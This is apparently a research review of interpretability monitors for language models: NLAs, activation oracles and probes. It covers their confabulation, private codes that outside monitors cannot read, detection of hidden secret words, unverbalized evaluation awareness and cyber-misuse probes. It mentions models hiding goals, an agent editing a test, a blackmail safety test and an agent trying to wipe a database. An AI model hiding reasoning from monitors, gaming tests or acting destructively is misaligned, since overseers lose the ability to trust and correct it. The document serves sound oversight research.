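Rewarding true claims directly can make free text more accurate, but it can also make it vaguer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the text became vague when a judge model rewarded true claims throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is unlikely to be wrong but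 isn't very useful. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer. Grading free text by the share of true claims is likely to cause the same problem, since a tool can raise its grade by saying less.

Monitors need details most when they have to choose between similar accounts of what happened. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on about 190 real conversations. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then produced false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge model ranked the accounts using either the transcript or the NLA text. On the paper's scale, 0% is the judge's score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored between 92% and 100% with the transcript. With NLA text, it scored 12% for one model and about 25% for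 the other, and with an activation oracle's answer to a general question, it scored 19%. Monitors were much better at identifying which conversation an NLA was describing. In the invoicing agent's case, NLA text might well reveal that the agent was editing a test, but a monitor would be unwise to rely on it for whether the total went from 19.99 to 20.00 or the other way round.

### Correct answers that don't come from the activation

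Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether such tools provide privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

Li and colleagues studied two forerunners of today's tools. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model on the same kind of question-answering data that activation oracles later used. In a typical test, the original model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. As a simple baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question but no activations.

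With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT beat the baseline in a few categories, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama. But passing a test is not evidence that a tool can read activations if a model can pass the same test without access to them.

LIT receives activations instead of the input text, but the activations contain much of that text. Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the input from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model. The language model named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for LIT. So a reader could recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own training, whether or not the original model represented the currency.

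To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which the reader and the original model had different knowledge. When the reader had knowledge that the original model lacked, it made up answers from that knowledge. This could seriously mislead an auditor checking whether a model has dangerous knowledge, because a reader with that knowledge might attribute it to the model.

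Secret words make a better test, since the reader cannot know from memory which word a particular model is hiding. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining them, to twelve Taboo models. Depending on the model, the NLA text named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. A reader could still reconstruct the model's hints and guess the word from them, because a model hinting at "moon" will write about the night sky. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Its oracle, trained on an ordinary model, could still often name the word when the Taboo model was supposed to be giving hints but had to write controlled text with few clues.

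Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA text about its own activations than from the document. That is good evidence that the NLA brought out something Qwen couldn't state when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 read the documents and did much better than Qwen did from either source, so an overseer with access to a stronger model wouldn't need the NLA for these questions.

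### How probes fail

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't supply "dollar" from memory. But it can only detect properties it was trained on, and it can learn the wrong one. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified a Taboo model's secret word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated question. But the training and test data both included activations from the same Taboo models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than its secret word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge.

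Probes also go out of date. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell almost to chance after the model they read had trained for another 1,500 steps. The information was still in the activations, and a simple mathematical realignment made it readable again. A linear probe may miss information altogether if the model stores it in a more complicated form.

These failures are at least fairly easy to catch if someone has fresh cases with known answers. The probe's accuracy falls on those cases, and the probe doesn't produce plausible prose that could distract from the drop.

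### An oracle that can't name one word

An oracle trained on a suspect model's own activations ought to be the best tool for reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then compared three kinds of oracle. These are the results for models that had trained only on Taboo and would cooperate by giving hints:

| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
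|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could often still find "moon". Models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret were harder for every oracle to read. The differences were smaller for these models, but training on a model with the same secret still gave no reliable advantage.

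A probe could still read the secret word from the activations of the oracle that failed to name it, and the fault was in the layers that turn this information into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because the word left a trace in all of its training activations but was never the answer to a question.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this trap by training the reader on an ordinary model and then using it on the suspect one. But this requires a version of the model without the problem, which an auditor may not have if the problem was present from early in training.

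### Why silence is weak evidence

Free-text tools often omit information that is present in the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an experiment on synthetic text with exact answers, in which some facts were 55% to 72% recoverable from the activations, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. NLA training rewards text that helps reconstruct the activation, and a short text can't include everything, so it may omit a fact that matters to an auditor in favor of one that is more useful for reconstruction.

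Results also depend on which tokens an investigator reads. In an Anthropic safety test that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This suspicion appeared less often in its NLA text than in the model's own words, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had read only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response. But even when they looked right next to the passage where the model wrote this, the NLA text didn't mention it.

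A tool's mention of a hidden goal can be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose a tool mentions a hidden goal at 20% of positions if the model has one and at 1% if it doesn't, and an auditor starts with even odds. A single mention raises the probability of a hidden goal to about 95%, but a single position without a mention lowers it only to about 45%. Ten positions without a mention would lower it to about 11% if each were an independent chance to find the goal. If the tool has a blind spot for that goal, the positions aren't independent, and the auditor could read a thousand of them and learn very little.

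Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of an explanation as clearing the model. A tool's failure to find something can be some evidence that it isn't there if the investigator has shown that the same tool reliably finds similar things they planted in the same model.

### Claims about reasoning

Most of these tests work because the answer appears in a text or because the researchers put it into the model. Researchers can rarely check claims about a model's reasoning in either way.

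Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this effect from the activations. The NLA text never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading the text could tell little about the hint's effect once the test kept them from guessing based on the correct answers. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, using wrong answers that a misleading hint might have caused. Their scores stopped improving after the first fifth of NLA training, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results count against that explanation, at least for the two models tested, because the activations contained the information but the text mostly left it out.

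Rerunning a model can't show whether it believes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect such a belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from thoughts of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Mentions of testing in the NLA text rose and fell roughly as they had predicted, which is decent evidence that the text tracks something real. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the mentions would have changed in the same way if the model were only registering that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark.

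An investigator also cannot assume that claims about reasoning have the same error rate as claims about the text. In the warm start, the verbalizer first learned to imitate descriptions written by Opus, which could read the text but had to guess what a model would be thinking.

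## Tests of whether an automatic score catches false text

Reconstruction training could in principle correct those guesses. If a false description makes an activation harder to rebuild, the reconstruction score will fall and the verbalizer will learn to stop writing such descriptions. The score would then be a check on free text that an NLA can compute for every explanation without labels or human readers.

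Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found weak evidence that a reconstruction score catches false text. When they deleted single claims from NLA text, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. But the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this last finding as a sign that the score measures closeness rather than truth. A measure of truth would not rank one false claim above another. Closeness would explain both this ranking and the larger effect of true claims, which are usually the closest of all.

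### NLAs that start from false descriptions

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner ran a more direct test in 2026, which Denamganaï summarises. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, differing only in the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start. One NLA started from Claude's ordinary guesses. For the other, they told Claude to work out what mattered in each snippet and then write something related but false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

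Claude Opus 4.8 then split the text from each NLA into claims and checked them against 1,000 new snippets:

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A plausible claim here is one that is true of the source text. (Zhang and Turner avoid the word "true" because a claim that gets the text wrong could conceivably still be right about the model's computation.)

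Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE but left 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible. It also cut the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds. A reader could not tell from the final scores alone, 0.70 and 0.68, that one of the NLAs had started from falsehoods.

Zhang and Turner suggest two ways a mostly false text could still rebuild an activation. One is that a few true words supply most of the information needed. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and the activation comes from that position. The post *some observations about nla explanations* describes removing paragraphs from NLA text to test a suspicion that the final paragraph mattered most because it discusses the last token. Zhang and Turner report that earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruins reconstruction,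 while removing the other two barely affects it. They also trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

The false claims may instead vary with the source in a regular way. Anyone who knows that a clock is always an hour fast can still use it to tell the time. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it has ample opportunity to learn this kind of error.

NLAs do recover from some kinds of bad starting text. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, then stopped entirely within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. In a third run, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, mostly as metaphors. The share of texts mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100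 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end, only 2 texts in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one was about Carthage College.

Training probably removes sentences that appear in every text because the texts are limited to 150 tokens, and these sentences take up space without helping to identify the activation. This should reassure an auditor who worries that one of Claude's opinions could appear in NLA text and be mistaken for an opinion of the model under study. But training removes these sentences because they are uninformative, whether or not they are false. A false claim that changes with the activation may help the reconstructor, and then the training objective would not favor removing it.

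These results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. NLAs for stronger models can be much more truthful. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61. It also did best on four of the five tasks Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, despite a lower FVE than both of the NLAs for smaller Claude models. FVE is relative to how much a model's activations vary, so values for different models are not on a common scale. Someone choosing between NLAs by FVE could easily pick the less truthful one.

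### Grading usefulness, support and writing separately

A text can become more useful and less truthful at the same time, and a single score will not show this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues therefore use three judges. All are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each is given only the information it needs.

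The usefulness judge answers questions from the NLA text without seeing the source. The source-support judge sees both, splits the NLA text into claims, and must quote the source when it rules a claim supported or contradicted. It is told to skip predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, so its grades mostly concern what the source says. The writing judge sees only the NLA text and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, repetition and contradictions. The invented names for Jonn Hart fail with the source-support judge because the source contradicts them, and with the writing judge because they contradict one another.

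An NLA could do well on easy questions just by conveying the topic. To check for this, Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similar sources with opposite answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. The judge answers once from the NLA text for the correct source and once from the text for the other source. The difference between the two log-probabilities of the right answer shows how much the text conveys about this particular source.

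That difference roughly doubled during training, from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 (in natural logarithms). Most of the difference came from the wrong text misleading the judge rather than the right text helping it. With no text, the judge was at chance. With the right text, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% late in training. So training adds specific information, but not enough for a reader to rely on the answer to a question like "Who lent the book?"

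How useful the text is also depends on what else the reader has. FVE can't show whether an NLA adds anything for a reader who could open the document. A comparison with the document itself can show this. Bazzani and Mossing made such a comparison, in which Qwen3-8B read NLA text from only four to eight activations per document.

Graded this way, the text of the four NLAs that Anthropic released was useful but largely unsupported, and the claims without support took up between 55% and 75% of it. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 7.4% of claims had support, which is very close to the 7.6% that Zhang and Turner found for their own NLA on the same model, using a different judge. (Some of that is probably luck. When Lek and colleagues retrained an NLA for this model, about 16% of its claims had support.)

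They also followed three NLAs through training and combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index. The index rose with FVE in all three, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. These correlations are less decisive than they look, because any two quantities that climb steadily during training will correlate. The results do show that a developer who watched only the FVE would have seen steady improvement while the text became less reliable. They don't show whether better reconstruction has to bring more confabulation, which could be tested by changing the reward.

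### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward itself. These NLAs scale every activation to length 1, so an activation is just a direction, and the reconstructor has to answer with a single direction *u*. If several activations *h* fit the same text, the lowest average error it can achieve depends only on their mean, μ:

min E ‖*h* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2‖μ‖

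Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without any text, a reconstructor that always outputs "right" has a squared error of 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down. The average is 2, and no other direction does better, because the four directions sum to zero.

If the text says that the activation is horizontal, a guess of "right" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average error is still 2, so there is no reward for ruling out half of the possibilities.

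If the text had said "right or up", it would also have ruled out half of the possibilities, but the remaining two would be neighbours. The reconstructor could then point halfway between them and reduce its error to about 0.59. The two texts contain the same amount of information, but only the one that moves the average improves the score.

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward both. Its reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and must estimate the noise. In the example, suppose the true activation points right, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 turns (1, 0) into (0.55, 0.5), which is nearly as close to up as to right. Without the text, the best estimate of the original activation is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0) and reduces the error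 to roughly 0.01.

Training does this at many noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can see the activation and doesn't need the text. With almost nothing but noise, it is back to guessing the average. About 96% of the variation that separated good texts from bad ones came from the levels in between. The reward for a text *z* is

*R*(*h*, *z*) = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the text, *R* is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. In the four-direction example, the word "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, which is exactly the information gained by halving the possibilities.

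Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with NLAs trained in the ordinary way:

| Model | NLA | Classification questions right | Behaviour prediction (F1) | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
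| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

(Behaviour prediction asks whether the model will answer, refuse or request clarification, and F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives each of these outcomes equal weight.)

On all three models, Flow-NLA produced clearer text with fewer unsupported claims, with a small loss in behaviour prediction on two of them. This is good evidence that confabulation doesn't have to grow as fast as it does under the ordinary recipe, although Lek and colleagues acknowledge other differences between the runs that could account for part of the gap. Even the best of these NLAs wrote text in which three claims in five had no support. The new reward still favours whatever helps to predict the activation and is computed without the source, so a higher *R* doesn't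 show that a claim is supported any more than a higher FVE does.

### Changing one claim at a time

Whole-text scores also don't show which claims the reconstruction depends on. Hiskias Dingeto tests this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by changing only one claim in the text. If NLA text about the invoicing agent said that it "edited the test file", the altered version might say "edited the invoicing program". Dingeto rebuilds the activation from each version and compares the scores. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the claim is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

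A claim can be grounded or true without being both. Šekrst and Geld give an example of how the score can fail to check a claim. Suppose an NLA produces the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to shift the rebuilt activation.

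Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit scored the NLA's texts by the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. The texts averaged 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and only 4.2% at a looser threshold of 0.02.

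These percentages are lower bounds because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control test, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%, not 2%. This correction is rough because the control was a different task, but it doesn't change the conclusion much.

The audit also depends on careful edits that change exactly one claim. The first language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this in only 68% of cases. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote some of the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures use a second model, which made valid edits 99.3% of the time. A cheaper method, which needs no editor, replaces the words of a claim with neutral filler and recomputes the score. Its results agreed almost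 perfectly with those from the careful edits.

If specific claims contribute so little, most of the score must come from the general meaning. Dingeto altered whole texts to check:

| Change to the text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score holds up when the text is reworded but falls when the content words are removed. Much of the text may also be unnecessary. In *nla explanations can be shortened without harming*, a small length penalty during training made the texts of a Qwen3-8B NLA about 40% shorter, with a fairly small drop in FVE.

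The details are often wrong because the activation doesn't contain them. Probes trained on single activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time, after a correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. The verbalizer writes specific claims anyway, and the score has little effect on which ones.

Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim. Using a separate truth judge to choose the best of five texts did little better, lowering the share of false claims from 75% to 69%. Usually, none of the five was accurate enough to be worth choosing.

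### Codes that only the paired model can read

Nobody knows exactly what an activation contains when a model reads real text, so Dingeto trained small models on simple template stories. Each story has a character, a place and an object, followed by an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto read the activation after the object but before the activity, so the activation can't contain the activity or what the character finds.

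In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's text scored 0.94 and got almost everything wrong:

| | Story | NLA text | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Find | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which were all false, and hardly at all on "Mia", which was true. The verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code, in which the wording carried information about the activation other than what the words mean. Even "paint" helped the reconstruction, although the model had not yet read about any activity.

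These codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs. To show that they were private, Dingeto scored the same texts with a second reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's output. For the types of detail that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the second reconstructor had simply been worse, fewer true claims would have been grounded too.

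A developer can use this swap as a routine check. A score from the trained pair measures how well the two models communicate with each other, and Denamganaï points out that this includes communication through conventions an outside monitor can't read. Developers who train a language model against a reward model face a similar problem, so they need a second evaluator that wasn't used in training.

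Paraphrasing is a weaker check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded NLA text, shuffled its bullet points and translated it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they concluded there was little sign of hidden messages. Their tests are good at catching codes in word order, punctuation or odd phrasing. But a code carried by a sentence's meaning would survive, because a careful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still puts her at the market. Dingeto attributes the errors in the released NLA mainly to missing information, not codes, but the paraphrase results alone would not establish this.

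### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy, called RECAP, leaves the NLA alone and changes the model that it reads. During the model's training, RECAP adds small linear classifiers that try to read chosen facts from its activations. The training objective becomes

*L* = *L*(language) + *w* · *L*(classifiers)

where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. The model is still learning to predict text, but it now also has to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Dingeto then discards these classifiers and trains new probes to measure the result, in case the model and its original classifiers have developed a code of their own.

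That precaution was useful in a larger experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Dingeto used the classifiers to predict which of 512 words had appeared recently. Their error was low, but new probes could recover almost nothing. Most of the words are absent from most passages, so the classifiers had achieved a low error by always outputting "absent". Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed this.

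In the story models, RECAP made the chosen facts fully readable while barely reducing the models' ability to predict text. New NLAs trained on these models stated the facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. The benefit was smaller on Pythia. When Dingeto chose 64 words, new probes detected them with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for a control model trained without RECAP. But only 44% of the words that the NLA reported had appeared, compared with 6% for the control, which is still poor for text that someone might want to rely on. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between what the probes could detect and what the NLA reported.

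The probes can check the NLA's text, however. A claim in the text that a word appeared is probably false if a probe finds no trace of that word. Dingeto tested this on text altered to include a false claim while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The alterations removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false claim would have incurred, so the score barely helped detect them. The probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but only 0.51, about chance, on the control model.

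Changing the text can't change the activation, so a probe is a better check than the score. But the control model's probe had the same advantage and failed, because that model's activations didn't hold the information in a form the probe could read. The RECAP model's probe also helps only with the chosen words. On other words, it did no better than the control's, even against random false claims.

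RECAP has to be part of the model's training, so an auditor can't add it to a finished model. With 64 words, the loss in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 it was clearly measurable. When Dingeto continued training without the classifiers, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

Even a reliable probe shows only that a fact is stored in the activation. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer where the chosen facts were readable, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may hardly have been using those facts at that layer. RECAP also needs correct labels to train on. These are easy to get when the question is whether a word appeared, and a developer could probably get them for whether an agent had edited a test. Nobody has comparable labels for whether the agent knew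 that the test was right.

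## Controlled comparisons of flags, scores and open answers

An activation oracle can describe an activation in a sentence, choose from a list of words or rate its own confidence. Researchers can see how much the form of the output matters by keeping the oracle and the activations the same and changing only what they ask for.

### Five ways to get a confidence from an oracle

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, did this with Taboo models that each hid one of 20 words. They tested four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Using 100 prompts for each Taboo model and three phrasings of the question to the oracle gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Each sample needed an answer and a confidence, and they compared five sources for the confidence:

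- the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed on the most common word
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when they asked how confident it was
- the probability of "very high" when the oracle had to answer that same question with one of five labels
- the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer, divided by the total for all 20 (candidate scoring)

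In the results below, AUROC compares the confidence of right and wrong answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. The ranges show how results vary across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Answers right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
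| Agreement of 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The written number did not reliably track accuracy. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, giving a calibration error of 0.78. Another was more confident, on average, when it was wrong. The five labels did better on the same question. "Very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample, so writing out the chosen label would have been no more informative than writing the number. But the probability of that label tended to be higher for right answers, so the oracles' internal computation evidently carried some information about their reliability that did not appear in the text.

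Candidate scoring helped because almost all wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidate words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 60%, "moon" 20%, and the other 19 candidates 5% between them. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret". Candidate scoring ignores "secret" because it isn't a candidate and divides 20 by 25, which gives "moon" with 80% confidence. On the samples where free text had failed, this method found the right word between a third and half of the time.

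However, candidate scoring needs a list that contains the answer. If the model is hiding "river", which isn't on the list, and the oracle gives "moon" 0.4% and the other candidates 0.1% between them, candidate scoring will again report "moon" with 80% confidence. Every model in the experiment hid a word from the list, so the good calibration result doesn't cover this case. An auditor could at least keep the total before the division, which is 25% in the earlier example and 0.5% in this one, since a low total warns that the list may be wrong.

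An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no list of candidate answers to score. A list made from the oracle's own free answers would help only partly. When none of 20 sampled answers named the secret word, scoring the full list still found it about a quarter of the time, but a list made from those answers would have missed it. When the auditor has no candidates or known cases, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using the agreement between sampled answers. Agreement gives the auditor a reasonable order for checking answers by hand, and tuning it on five secret words with known answers is enough to make it usable as a rough probability too.

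### Choosing between "evaluation" and "deployment"

For some questions the list is obvious. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, examined whether interpretability tools can detect that a model has recognised a test when the model doesn't say so. To know the correct answers, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. The tools were built from the ordinary version of the model, so they could not have learned what the sign meant, and they read activations from before the sign appeared.

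Donnelly and colleagues asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They subtracted its score for "deployment" from its score for "evaluation" instead of reading a written answer. Because language models can favour an option for its position in the question, they repeated this with the options reversed and averaged the two results. Suppose the activation contributes +0.5 towards "evaluation" and the oracle has a bias of 2 towards whichever option comes last. The result is 2.5 when "evaluation" comes last and −1.5 when "deployment" does. Either result alone would mostly reflect the bias, but their average is 0.5, the activation's contribution.

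Averaging matters more for a yes/no verdict than for AUROC, because a constant bias does not change AUROC. The best of the 18 versions of the oracle test used only one order, and its median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.632. The ordinary model, which had no oracle training, reached 0.580 with the same activations and the same 18 versions. The best probe reached 0.661, and the best reading from the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, reached 0.717. None of these methods is reliable, and their scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of several versions on the same prompts.

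The two-way choice gives one number per prompt, which can be compared with the section sign without judging any prose, but it discards the reason for the model's belief. A model may notice that a question looks like an exam question, or it may suspect that the user is testing its behaviour. The section sign mostly tracked exam-like questions. It appeared on 72% of the prompts where the ordinary model remarked that the question looked like a test, and on 17% of the others. Where the ordinary model suspected the user's intent, the sign appeared on 11% of prompts, compared with 24% elsewhere. An auditor who fears that a model behaves well only under observation needs to know which reason applies, and the answer "evaluation" covers both. The choice also has no option for a model that hasn't considered whether it is being evaluated.

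### Probes and language-model monitors

Comparisons between probes and language-model monitors are less controlled, because the two differ in their inputs and training as well as their outputs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, and gives a score at every token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on over a million labelled passages, each containing a single request, action or explanation.

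Each monitor was set to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that rated each passage from 0 to 100, caught 72.7%. In one conversation, a user described destroying a billing database as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged both the request to overwrite the records with random bytes and the agent's attempt to do so, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

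This doesn't establish that activations are a better source than text. Kimi K3 had only a policy and one attempt at each passage, while the probe had all those labelled examples. The labels, including those in the test set, came from a more elaborate language-model procedure, and the probe could have learned that procedure's tendencies. A fairer test would be to train a text classifier on the same labels. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, in which a text-only classifier was about as good as one using activations at detecting whether three reasoning steps were present.

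The probe's lead also depended on the data. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests, with the monitors at a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 31% of Kimi K3's, though the 31% is rough because Kimi K3 flagged only one harmless request. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, at the looser setting, the probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one, although Kimi K3 had the easier task of rating whole sessions.

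When Alfano and colleagues trained probes with one label per conversation, the probes became better at recognising that a conversation contained harm and worse at locating it. Labelling each passage had the opposite effect. The median conversation in their data is about 19,000 tokens long, so a probe whose score also locates the harm would save a reviewer a lot of reading.

#### Cost per transcript

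A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. With 64 simultaneous users, the cyber probe slowed Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe and Beam shared hardware, and by 0.6% when the probe had an extra GPU. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) adds that this saving depends on having kept the activations when the monitored model processed the text. Otherwise, the model has to process the text again.

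For a language-model monitor, the form of the output can account for most of the bill. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

cost = *r*(in) × tokens read + *r*(out) × *n* × tokens written

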